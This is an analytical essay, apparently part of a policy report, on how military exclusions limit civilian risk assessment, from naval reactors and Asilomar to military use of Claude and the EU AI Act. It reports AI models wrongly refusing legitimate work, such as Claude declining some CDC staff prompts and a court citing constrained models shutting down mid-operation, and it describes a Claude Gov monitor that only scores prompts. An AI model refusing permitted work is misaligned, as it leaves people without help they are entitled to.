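The US Navy's reactors have a good safety record without a civilian regulator. Admiral Hyman Rickover built up the programme from the late 1940s, and a 1982 presidential order preserved his arrangement, in which a single director with an eight-year term is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal. The programme reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. This claim has some independent support, because Congress's audit agency reviewed the programme's laboratories and training sites in 1991 and found no significant deficiencies.

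Civilian assessors could also use the navy's record as evidence. If an accident has never happened in *n* reactor-years, its rate is below about 3/*n* per reactor-year, with 95% confidence. The Reactor Safety Study could cite 200 reactor-years in 1975, which ruled out only rates above one accident in about 67 reactor-years. With 7,000 reactor-years, the limit falls to about one in 2,300. If naval and civilian reactors were comparable, excluding the navy would therefore make civilian reactors look less well proven than they are. They are only partly comparable, because naval reactors are smaller, use different fuel and have crews under military discipline.

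The Soviet navy also regulated itself, with much worse results. Eight crew members of the submarine K-19 died within weeks of a cooling failure in July 1961, and an explosion during refuelling at Chazhma Bay killed ten people in August 1985. Safety under separate military rules can evidently be excellent or terrible. The American success seems to come from long tenure, clear responsibility and strict training, which a civilian body could adopt too. The American record does not show that an assessor can safely skip programmes that lack these practices.

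### Exclusion or secrecy

The gaps in nuclear risk assessment had different causes and need different remedies. One way to separate them is to ask whether a wider civilian remit would have closed each gap even if governments had kept the same information secret.

| Blind spot | Main cause | Would a wider remit have closed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Army reactor accident missing from the commercial study | Exclusion | Yes, because the accident was public |
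| Weapons plants without an outside inspector before 1988 | Exclusion | Yes, with inspectors cleared to see secrets |
| Waste from the Greenwich reactor | Exclusion | Yes |
| Submarine fuel outside safeguards | Exclusion | Partly, because reactor designs are secret |
| Explosion at Mayak | Secrecy | No |
| Doses near test sites | Secrecy and poor measurement | No |
| Iraq's enrichment programme | Concealment and narrow inspections | No |

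Mayak is the clearest case of secrecy. The Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev, then in exile in Britain, described the disaster there in a magazine article in 1976, and some Western experts did not believe him. Documents released in the United States in 1977 showed that the CIA had known about an accident at the site for years, but the Soviet government admitted it only in 1989. To cover waste tanks at weapons plants, the Reactor Safety Study would have needed evidence from an intelligence agency. A reviewer with a security clearance might have obtained that evidence, but widening the study's stated scope would not have been enough.

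In other cases, secrecy affected figures that civilian officials published. The British government issued a short account of the Windscale fire in 1957 but withheld the full inquiry report until 1988. The reactor had also been making polonium-210, then an ingredient of bomb triggers, and some of it escaped. Official British estimates of the fire's health effects left out polonium until 1983, when a researcher outside government drew attention to it. The estimates had always covered the site, but they lacked a fact about its weapons work.

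## Military exclusions in biological research

In genetics, scientists chose a military exclusion for themselves at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, whereas governments imposed most of the exclusions in nuclear safety. The organisers kept weapons off the agenda, although one of the governments that had sent delegates was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. People still call for "another Asilomar" when a new technology looks dangerous, most recently AI.

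### A conference about accidents

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join genes from a monkey virus to bacterial genes and planned to put the combination into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Colleagues objected, and Berg postponed the *E. coli* step. A newly discovered enzyme soon made such combinations much easier. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could assess the dangers.

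Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counts about 150 participants from 13 countries at the Asilomar meeting, and 16 journalists who promised to publish nothing until it ended. The participants argued up to the last minute. On the final morning, Berg called for a show of hands on a provisional statement that the organisers had written overnight, and only four or five people voted against it.

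That June, the organisers published *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), which sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each level to a set of precautions. These ranged from the ordinary habits of a hospital laboratory, such as not eating at the bench, to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. For the riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The organisers asked scientists not to attempt some experiments for the time being, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

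All these precautions work only if the experimenter wants to keep the organism contained. They offer no protection against someone who intends to release it, so the organisers' view of the risks included accidents but not attacks.

Within those limits the conference worked well. The day after it closed, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Revised versions of the NIH guidelines are still in use. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments with no documented harm to public health.

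### Why the organisers left out weapons

The usual explanation for leaving biological weapons out of the Asilomar meeting is that a treaty had already settled the matter. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states promise never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that the participants did not discuss them because the convention had "apparently" dealt with them. The South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar*, a column about a *Nature* article on the meeting, is harsher. According to the column, the organisers knew that many participants were worried about germ warfare, but they feared an alarmist reaction and used the treaty as a pretext.

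According to Meselson (1975), a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, the treaty took effect on 26 March 1975. The scientists' conference had ended four weeks earlier.

The best evidence of what the organisers were thinking is a letter that one of them, the microbiologist David Baltimore, wrote on 22 May 1975 to Fred Iklé, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Baltimore (1975) explained that the conference had not discussed weapons because "we were more concerned about the potential public health consequences" of current research. He thought the treaty's ban "would seem" to apply to recombinant DNA work for weapons, but he asked whether the United States read it that way and whether other governments might read it differently. His questions suggest that he had not been certain the ban applied when the conference met in February.

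The question was still not fully settled in March 1976, more than nine months later. In a letter to a Senate staff member that enclosed Baltimore's correspondence with the agency, Meselson (1976) wrote that the convention certainly prohibited such uses, but that an explicit official statement on the record would help.

Looking back in 2004, Berg gave a different reason. Critics had faulted the conference for ignoring biological warfare, gene therapy and modified crops, and he replied that these possibilities were "still far in the future". A three-day meeting had to concentrate on the experiments that laboratories were about to do. This is a good defence of leaving out crops and gene therapy, but it was wrong about weapons. The Soviet government had decided to develop them years earlier, although Berg could not have known that.

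The historian Susan Wright argues that the organisers of Asilomar had to exclude military, industrial and medical applications to protect NIH's earlier decision to develop voluntary safety controls. She called the conference "an inherently political event" in an email quoted in Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again*, a post for the campaign group Biosafety Now, of which she is a member. Some evidence supports her. A panel of lawyers at the conference warned that government would insist on a say, and Fredrickson writes that the warning made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. Berg also learned shortly before the meeting that Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on a key technique, and he kept quiet about it. This shows that he was willing to withhold an awkward fact to protect the meeting, but not that he left out weapons for the same reason.

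American scientists also had grounds to think the danger was receding. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the army had destroyed its stocks. Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, found that in 1975, the year of the conference, American support for research on chemical weapons and biological defence was at its lowest since the war. The organisers probably chose a narrow subject because it was urgent and manageable, and the treaty made that choice easy to defend.

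### The Soviet delegates

Five Soviet scientists attended the conference. Their leader, according to the US National Library of Medicine, was A. A. Bayev, who directed the Institute of Molecular Biology in Moscow. Two of the others came from Moscow's Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry, whose director, Yuri Ovchinnikov, did not attend. At the end, a Soviet spokesman said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

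Ovchinnikov had done more than any other scientist to bring genetic engineering into the Soviet weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on interviews with former weapons scientists because the official documents are still secret. By their account, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to argue that the country needed weapons based on modern biology. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and he may have cared more about the funding than the weapons. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

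The public and secret histories ran side by side:

| Date | In public | In secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Governments finish drafting the Biological Weapons Convention | A Soviet edict gives military biotechnology high priority |
| April 1972 | The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain sign it | The Soviet Union is already in breach of its terms |
| 1974 | Berg and his colleagues call for a pause in some experiments | The Soviet government sets up Biopreparat, a weapons organisation with civilian cover |
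| February 1975 | Scientists meet at Asilomar | Soviet institutes are carrying out a weapons decree of 1973 |
| March 1975 | The convention takes effect | The programme continues |

Cobb writes that the Soviet delegates were involved in this programme, and the Emerald column adds that they hid their links to it and exploited the Western belief that Soviet science was backward. The Shemyakin Institute's link to the programme is well documented. Zilinskas quotes an interview in which a recent director praised Ovchinnikov and said the institute was one of five Academy of Sciences institutes chosen to carry out decrees of 1973, 1981 and 1985, although he described their purpose as "biosecurity". It is less clear how much each delegate knew. The programme was more secret than the nuclear one, and even senior managers in its civilian branch did not learn how the armed forces meant to use the weapons.

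Zilinskas calls the Soviet biological weapons programme by far the world's largest and most sophisticated. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said it employed more than 30,000 people at its height. The military also ran its own laboratories. President Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive work in 1992 and admitted that it had broken the treaty.

### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

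In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a military laboratory in the city and asked Moscow for an explanation in 1980, but could not send anyone to investigate. In 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and repeated the meat explanation to American scientists, including Meselson, who found it plausible.

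Meselson led a team to the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes. The team also used a list of victims' names, the dates on their gravestones and interviews with their families to work out where each person had been in the daytime in early April 1979. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran south from the military compound to the edge of the city, and farm animals had died of anthrax along the same line as far as 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind blew in that direction on Monday 2 April. The team concluded in *Science* in 1994 that anthrax spores had escaped from the compound into the air.

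The exclusion of military uses at Asilomar did not cause the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax accident or the fifteen years of uncertainty about it. The conference concerned recombinant DNA, and a 2016 genetic study of the victims' preserved tissue found no sign that anyone had engineered the strain. Even a civilian panel with the widest possible remit would have been told that tainted meat caused the outbreak. Secrecy hid the real cause, and outsiders had no means to check because the Biological Weapons Convention, as Wright explains, has no verification provisions and depends largely on its members' good faith. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

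Until the 1990s, an assessor estimating how often dangerous microbes escape from laboratories would have lacked one of the deadliest cases on record. The case involved anthrax, which civilian laboratories also work with, for example to make vaccines, so it was relevant to civilian estimates too.

### Would a debate in 1975 have changed anything?

A discussion of weapons at Asilomar could hardly have prevented the Soviet decision, which the government had made between 1969 and 1971. Scientists probably could not have reversed it either. Zilinskas describes a system in which the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, left military matters almost entirely to the defence ministry, and few officials knew that the programme existed.

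A resolution passed in California would have done little to change minds in Moscow, since even the destruction of the American arsenal had not. When a Soviet delegation visited the former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still working on offensive weapons.

A public discussion might even have helped the programme's supporters. Soviet officers tended to read Western publications as signs of official plans, because a Soviet article on such a subject would have had official approval. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals cited American budget papers as proof that the Pentagon had long worked on "genetic weapons". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the Soviet programme, could have cited a transcript of worried American biologists in the same way.

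Later talks between the American and Soviet academies support this pessimism. In October 1986 their delegations met confidentially in Moscow to discuss biological weapons, according to a summary by the US National Academy of Sciences (1986). The American chairman was the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had voted against the Asilomar statement, and the host was the Shemyakin Institute. The academies met there again in October 1989 and visited a military medical institute in Leningrad the next day (National Academy of Sciences 1989). The Soviet programme outlasted both meetings and ended after a defector had described it to British and American intelligence in 1989 and the Soviet state had collapsed. The talks were private and came late, so they don't rule out that open pressure in 1975 would have had some effect.

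Public pressure had worked in the United States. Wright reports that thousands of scientists signed a petition against chemical and biological weapons in 1967, and that a Senate committee voted in 1969 to cut all $16 million for offensive research on them. Nixon renounced biological weapons within months. Wright thinks his precise reasons remain obscure, but she also mentions the weapons' doubtful military value and the fear that cheap germ weapons would strengthen small countries against large ones. Soviet scientists had no comparable way to press their government.

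Berg's experience suggests that a debate on weapons could have broken up the Asilomar meeting. He thought the meeting succeeded because the scientists settled the issue before fixed opposing camps had formed, and he doubted that such a meeting could resolve questions on which people already held deep and conflicting convictions. The participants barely managed to agree on containment in the time they had, and a dispute between American and Soviet delegates about whose government was cheating would have left them less time.

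But a simple condemnation of biological weapons would probably have passed. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty, so its delegates could comfortably have voted for such a text and might have attracted suspicion if they refused. In February 2025 some 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary, and biological weapons were one of their main themes. Cobb, who took part in those sessions, reports no breakdown. The group published 27 documents, each of which needed the support of only a tenth of the participants, so there was no final vote like Berg's. Wain-Hobson complains that condemning weapons was the easy part. Participants said little about *gain-of-function* research, in which virologists alter viruses to learn how dangerous they might become, although the organisers had invited them to discuss it.

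The 1975 organisers also had an easier option that would have taken no conference time. Their committee met in September 1974, five months before Asilomar, and Baltimore could have sent his letter to Iklé then. The published statement could have included the reply and a plain sentence that nobody had assessed deliberate misuse. This would not have stopped the Soviet programme, but readers would have known that the question was open. The Emerald column reports that a statement issued with the final declaration did mention biological warfare, though weakly and with large loopholes.

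### The American army's laboratories

The safety rules that came out of Asilomar reached American military laboratories. A scientist from the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research had attended the conference. NIH could enforce its 1976 guidelines only by withdrawing its own grants, so it could not enforce them at army laboratories, which had a separate budget. But the other federal departments that did recombinant DNA research, including the Defense Department, agreed to follow the guidelines as a matter of policy. Private companies that took no federal money were under less obligation than the army.

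Rules separate from the safety guidelines governed the purpose of research. On the day Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, signed a memorandum that confined American biological research to defence. It still allowed work on "offensive aspects" of biological agents where this was necessary to plan a defence. Wright points out that the test was therefore the researcher's motive, not the product of the research, which left a grey area where outsiders could not easily tell defence from offence.

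The treaty required a further review, which the government was to conduct itself. In *United States Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention*, a memorandum to the White House, Deputy Secretary of State Ingersoll explained that the government had to destroy its remaining weapons material or convert it to peaceful use by 26 December 1975. It also had to ensure that all its departments' future work complied with the treaty.

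In the 1980s, outsiders used environmental law to force a review of the US army's biological defence research. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before they go ahead, and Congress gave the armed forces no general exemption. When the army planned a laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah to test equipment against airborne germs, the Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group led by Jeremy Rifkin, sued. In May 1985 a federal judge blocked the project because the army's environmental assessment was inadequate. The group then challenged the whole biological defence programme. The army settled in 1987 by agreeing to review all of it, and it published the final study in 1989.

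The review made the army describe in public what its laboratories and contractors did, which microbes they handled and what might happen in an accident. Utah officials and local residents used the process to object to the army's plan for a laboratory of the highest containment level at Dugway, and the army dropped the plan in 1988. The review does not seem to have revealed any important secrets. A civilian law with no military exclusion had produced a useful civilian assessment of military work.

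The review also had limits. The army wrote the study itself, concluded that the programme posed little risk to the public and carried on. Environmental law deals with what might escape from a laboratory, so the study did not settle whether other governments might reasonably see the research as offensive. The law also does not force agencies to publish secrets. In a 1981 case about nuclear weapons in Hawaii, the Supreme Court held that the navy might have to study the effects of storing the weapons there but did not have to release a classified study. An assessment can therefore cover military work even if the results stay secret.

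### The disclosures of 2001

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb without live germs in it. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small factory from commercial equipment to find out whether others could do so unnoticed, and had used only harmless microbes. A third agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, to test the American vaccine against it.

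Officials said that all three projects were defensive and legal. That position was reasonable under the Kissinger memorandum, but the same claim from Moscow would have convinced few people in Washington. The United States had not mentioned the projects in the annual declarations that treaty members exchange to build trust. Less than two months earlier, it had also rejected a draft agreement that would have added compulsory declarations and visits to the treaty.

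The environmental review of the 1980s did not cover these projects, which came later and belonged to agencies other than the army. Widening the remit of civilian reviews would not have been enough to expose them, because the reviewers would not have known they existed. The ambiguous boundary between defence and offence was a larger problem, which a reviewer with security clearance could have examined.

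Two weeks after the *Times* report, somebody began posting letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded in 2010 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the army's biological defence institute in Maryland, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the National Research Council found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history came from inside a defence laboratory. Neither the NIH guidelines nor the environmental review addressed that danger, because both dealt with accidents.

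### Misuse enters civilian review

Nearly thirty years after sponsoring the Asilomar conference, the National Academies published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), in which a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink examined how hostile governments or terrorists might misuse the results of legitimate research. The report named seven kinds of experiment that deserved extra scrutiny before they began, such as work that could make a vaccine ineffective. It also asked journals to consider the security risks of what they published, and recommended a national advisory board. The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity the same year.

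Fink's committee wanted existing bodies, rather than a new system of inspectors, to review research. The local biosafety committees that institutions had set up under the NIH guidelines would do the first review, and the NIH advisory committee would handle difficult cases. Both had existed since the 1970s and could have asked about misuse from the start, but they did not because the scientists who shaped their work had defined the danger as accidental.

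This delay is the harm most plausibly traced to the choice made at Asilomar, but its extent is uncertain. No civilian laboratory under the guidelines is known to have supplied a weapons programme with recombinant organisms in those years. Reviewers in 1976 would have had little idea which experiments to worry about, and they might have slowed useful research, as Fink's committee feared heavy controls would. But a generation of biologists trained under rules that treated safety as a matter of gloves, filters and air locks, and many of them were unprepared when security officials began to question their work after 2001.

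The Fink committee's 2004 proposals applied mainly to universities and other institutions that already followed the NIH guidelines, so secret weapons laboratories remained outside civilian review, as they had been in 1975. Inspecting them would require a stronger treaty, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. The UN's AI panel is in a weaker position than the committee was, because its mandate excludes the military misuse of biology altogether.

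## Whether military and civilian AI can be told apart

Radiation damages cells in the same way whether its source is military or civilian, so scientists could use the medical records of atomic bomb survivors to set dose limits for power station workers. AI has no universal mechanism like this, so a military failure is evidence about civilian AI only if the two uses share its cause, such as the model, its supplier, its training data or the people who work on it.

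### Shared models

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines how easily one state can tell whether another is using a general-purpose model for civilian or military ends. Hickey, who wrote the paper at OpenAI, found the two hard to separate at every stage, from the chips and data that go into a model to the products that companies build on it. For example, a model that helps doctors diagnose patients could also help medics sort casualties on a battlefield. An army still has to test a civilian model and connect it to its own equipment, but Hickey argues that this costs less with general-purpose models than with narrow ones. An army that changes a model less is more likely to inherit its faults, but Hickey did not measure failure rates, so his argument supports this only indirectly.

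American forces began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to an appeals court order quoted in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used Claude to analyse intelligence through Maven, a data platform supplied by the software company Palantir. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that Maven's users have since moved to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and that the Pentagon also offers commercial models on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work. Besliu reports that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence division, has used Google Photos, a consumer product, to help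 identify potential targets.

In Anthropic's 2026 lawsuit against the Pentagon, neither side disputed that large language models can repeat mistaken judgments from their training data, or that the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a May hearing in a parallel case, one appeals judge worried that the model was "still unpredictable". The same concern applies to a hospital that uses such a model.

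### Shared suppliers, data and staff

A dispute over military use can also cut civilian agencies off from an AI tool. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not lift two limits on military and surveillance use. In the California order, Judge Rita Lin wrote that within about a week the government's personnel office had blocked Claude, the Treasury had removed it and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access to it. She also noted that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had refused a request to authorise a Claude model. It is unclear how much civilian work suffered, but anyone estimating a public agency's risk of suddenly losing its AI supplier would have needed to know about a defence contract.

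Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that depending on a single model had been a mistake. The Pentagon now buys from several companies, which protects it better against a fault in any one model. But these companies also sell to civilians, so a fault in one of their models could still affect both military and civilian users.

The evidence on training data is thinner. Besliu writes that military systems may learn from data that is classified, collected without consent or skewed by the operations that produced it. If a company retrained its commercial face-recognition software on images from a military operation, the software could carry that skew into civilian use. Besliu names two firms that take part in EU-funded defence projects and also develop dual-use AI. Indra leads a €13.5 million project on handling cyber incidents across military networks and markets a system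 called IndraMind for both defence and civil infrastructure. Hensoldt takes part in an €18 million project on AI for military settings with little data. Neither has explained what stops data and tools from passing between its military and civilian work, although Hensoldt says that none of its mission computers or military sensors have gone into civilian use. These cases show how such a transfer could happen, but they are not evidence that one has happened.

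Some people also work on both military and civilian AI. In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including the technology chiefs of Palantir and Meta and the product chief of OpenAI. Staff who move between military and civilian work can carry knowledge of a failure with them, which would help civilian developers fix it. But this is the weakest of the four links, because shared staff do not make two systems fail in the same way.

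### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's version of Claude allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered that every AI contract include a similar clause.

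Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to drop the two remaining limits. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He wrote that the company based the limits on its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations. In effect, he was using what the company had learned from training and testing its models to predict how they would fail in war. The Pentagon objected mainly on grounds of authority. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department.

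Hegseth threatened to blacklist Anthropic or to use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He chose the blacklist, and in early March he designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The two court cases have had opposite results so far. On 27 August Judge Lin struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. A Pentagon memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable the model during a war, but Lin found that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

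The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its staff's prompts until Anthropic and its partners found a solution. Judges are therefore treating over-cautious safeguards, a documented civilian fault, as a possible military one.

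The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, BBC News Mundo reported. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact. Palantir supplies Maven, so Sankar had a reason to play down any difficulty. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

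### How the AI Act separates the two

American officials and Anthropic fought over the terms of a contract. In the EU, the AI Act draws the line by purpose, and because of the word "exclusively" in Article 2(3), one civilian purpose is enough to bring a system within the Act, at least for that purpose. Recital 24 explains how the rule works in mixed cases:

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
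| A company builds a targeting program only for armies | No |
| A company sells one image-analysis program to an army and to the police | Yes, and the company must make the program comply, but the army's own use stays outside |
| An army buys a program from the civilian market and uses it in war | Not to the army's use, but still to civilian customers |
| The police use an army's program, even temporarily | Yes, and the police must make sure that it complies |

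In the second and third situations, the Act covers the same software for some users but not for others. Regulators could then receive reports of its failures from the police but none from the army, even though the lawmakers recognised that military and civilian uses overlap.

A company that sells to both military and civilian customers can make one product that complies with the AI Act or build a separate military version that is exempt. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou doubts that a separate version would be worth the cost, partly because she considers the Act's requirements very basic. If she is right, companies will often sell armies and civilians the same product, and military failures will be more informative about civilian use. But a defense ministry might pay for a separate version for other reasons, such as secrecy.

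### Checks when a system enters civilian life

Critics accept that the Act covers a military system once the police adopt it, but they consider this too late. Besliu quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, who argues that by then regulators cannot fully examine how the developers collected the data, trained the model or built assumptions into it. Frank Slijper of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, adds that military systems keep changing, so they would need continued checks after the first assessment.

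Suppose a police force takes over an army's program for spotting suspicious behaviour in crowds. Inspectors could run it on thousands of recorded scenes and measure how often it raised a false alarm. They would find it much harder to learn whether it flagged people for wearing a certain kind of clothing, because nobody had to document the training data to civilian standards and some of the images might be secret. Unless a test scene included that clothing, the fault would stay hidden until the police used the program. Ajanovic also says that agencies constantly adapt security technology for other uses, for example when they use counterterrorism tools on street activists.

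A defender of the Act can reply that it puts the burden of proof on the police. If they cannot show that a system meets the requirements, they may not lawfully use it, so missing records should count against the system. This answer is strong in principle, but it depends on an authority noticing the change of use, and Besliu reports that the EU has no institution with the power to track AI systems financed by its defence fund after a project ends. The critics' case is stronger for systems such as face recognition, where the developer's choice of data largely determines whom the software misidentifies, than for a program that predicts engine repairs, which a civilian buyer can test fairly well from the outside.

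### National security in the EU's courts

The EU's Court of Justice has usually allowed narrower security exceptions than the AI Act does. In *Commission v Poland* (2020), which concerned governments that refused to take in asylum seekers under an EU scheme, it required security exceptions to be read strictly. Vogiatzoglou reads the *La Quadrature du Net* judgment of the same year as limiting the national security exception to what governments do without private firms. On that reading, Article 2(3) is too broad, because it also excludes contractors from the Act. She argues that the case law forms part of the EU's primary law and so overrides the Act.

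In 2020 the EU Court of Justice was interpreting existing legislation on electronic privacy, and nothing in its judgment clearly obliges lawmakers to regulate military AI. The Euratom rulings on British naval reactors show that the Court will accept a complete military exclusion when it thinks a treaty's drafters intended one. In a 2021 case about a Slovenian soldier's guard duty, it applied EU working-time rules to soldiers' ordinary duties, but not to military operations or operational training. A similar rule for AI would cover an army's payroll software but not its targeting software, regardless of who ran them.

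The Court has also defined national security, but the definition is hard to apply to software. *La Quadrature du Net* limited the term to serious threats to the state's basic structures, such as terrorism, that are present or foreseeable. Public security covers the general and permanent risk of crime and disorder. A program that watches a railway station for abandoned bags might serve national security during a terrorist alert and public security a month later. As Vogiatzoglou points out, its maker cannot know which purpose it will serve when putting it on the market. The boundary is even harder to find because *Tsakouridis* (2010), on Germany's attempt to expel a convicted drug dealer, had described public security in terms similar to those the Court later used for national security.

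Data protection law adds a partial safeguard. Vogiatzoglou argues that if a security agency's AI uses personal data that a telephone company collected, EU data protection rules still apply where the AI Act does not. Those rules would help people whose data the agency misused, but would probably produce little evidence on how often the system fails.

### Reasons the evidence may not carry over

Armies also use systems that have no close civilian counterpart. A missile seeker that recognises radar signals, or a program that tells one tank from another, has a narrow task and learned from data that civilians rarely collect. Its error rate is almost useless for predicting a chatbot's. Ajanovic warns against civilian use of military systems because they are built around threat detection and secrecy, but that design also makes their failure records a poor guide to ordinary civilian software.

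The military and civilian versions of a model can differ even when they share a brand. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Safeguards in the commercial product can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor only gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see, and the monitor cannot affect the model's behaviour. An assessor could not use the military version to estimate how often the commercial one wrongly refuses a request, or how often its safeguards catch a criminal. Factual errors are more likely to carry over from one version to the other, provided that the two share most of their training.

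Military and civilian AI are also used under different conditions. An official who spoke to Vincent pays for Claude privately and can do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil does not let its users build AI agents or connect the model to their email. The military version may therefore make fewer of the mistakes that agents make when they act on their own. Judge Lin's finding that risk grows with less supervision supports this, and some military records would then understate the risks of civilian use. Records from a wartime targeting cell could overstate those risks, because an enemy tries to deceive the cell and its staff have little time to check the output.

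Classified networks make military uses of AI harder to check. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so even though it built the model, it does not know how the model performed on those networks.

### Data that would settle the question

Assessors could measure how much military evidence carries over if they had records from both sides. Let *e* be the failure rate they expect in civilian use from civilian tests alone, and *m* the rate that the military records on a comparable task. If a share *w* of the difference carries over, the corrected civilian estimate is

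e + w(m − e)

In the earlier invented example, *w* was 0.5. To find its true value, assessors would need past versions of a model for which they also knew *c*, the failure rate that civilian users later experienced. For a single version, *w* is (c − e)/(m − e). If civilian tests predicted failures in 2% of tasks (*e*), the military recorded 6% (*m*) and civilians later experienced 3% (*c*), then *w* would be 0.25, meaning that a quarter of the gap between the civilian prediction and the military rate carried over to civilian use. The result for one version could be due to chance, so assessors would have to combine many. A civilian panel could safely ignore military records if *w* were near zero, but if it were near one, those records would be almost as useful as civilian ones.

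Each record would have to include the exact model version, the task, the number of uses, the conditions, and whether a person checked the output before anyone acted on it. Some of this information probably exists. Judge Lin found that cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before the military uses it, by giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with those of other models and people. Civilian assessors could run the same kind of test on the commercial version.

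The Pentagon's move away from Claude in 2026 could also help show whether the models that do best in civilian tests do best in military use. Maven's analysts went on doing similar work with different models, so the Pentagon could compare their errors before and after the switch. It would need about 1,150 checked tasks for each model to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 4% by the usual statistical standards, which a large intelligence organisation could presumably supply. So far Michael has offered only impressions, telling reporters that users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found Grok faster.

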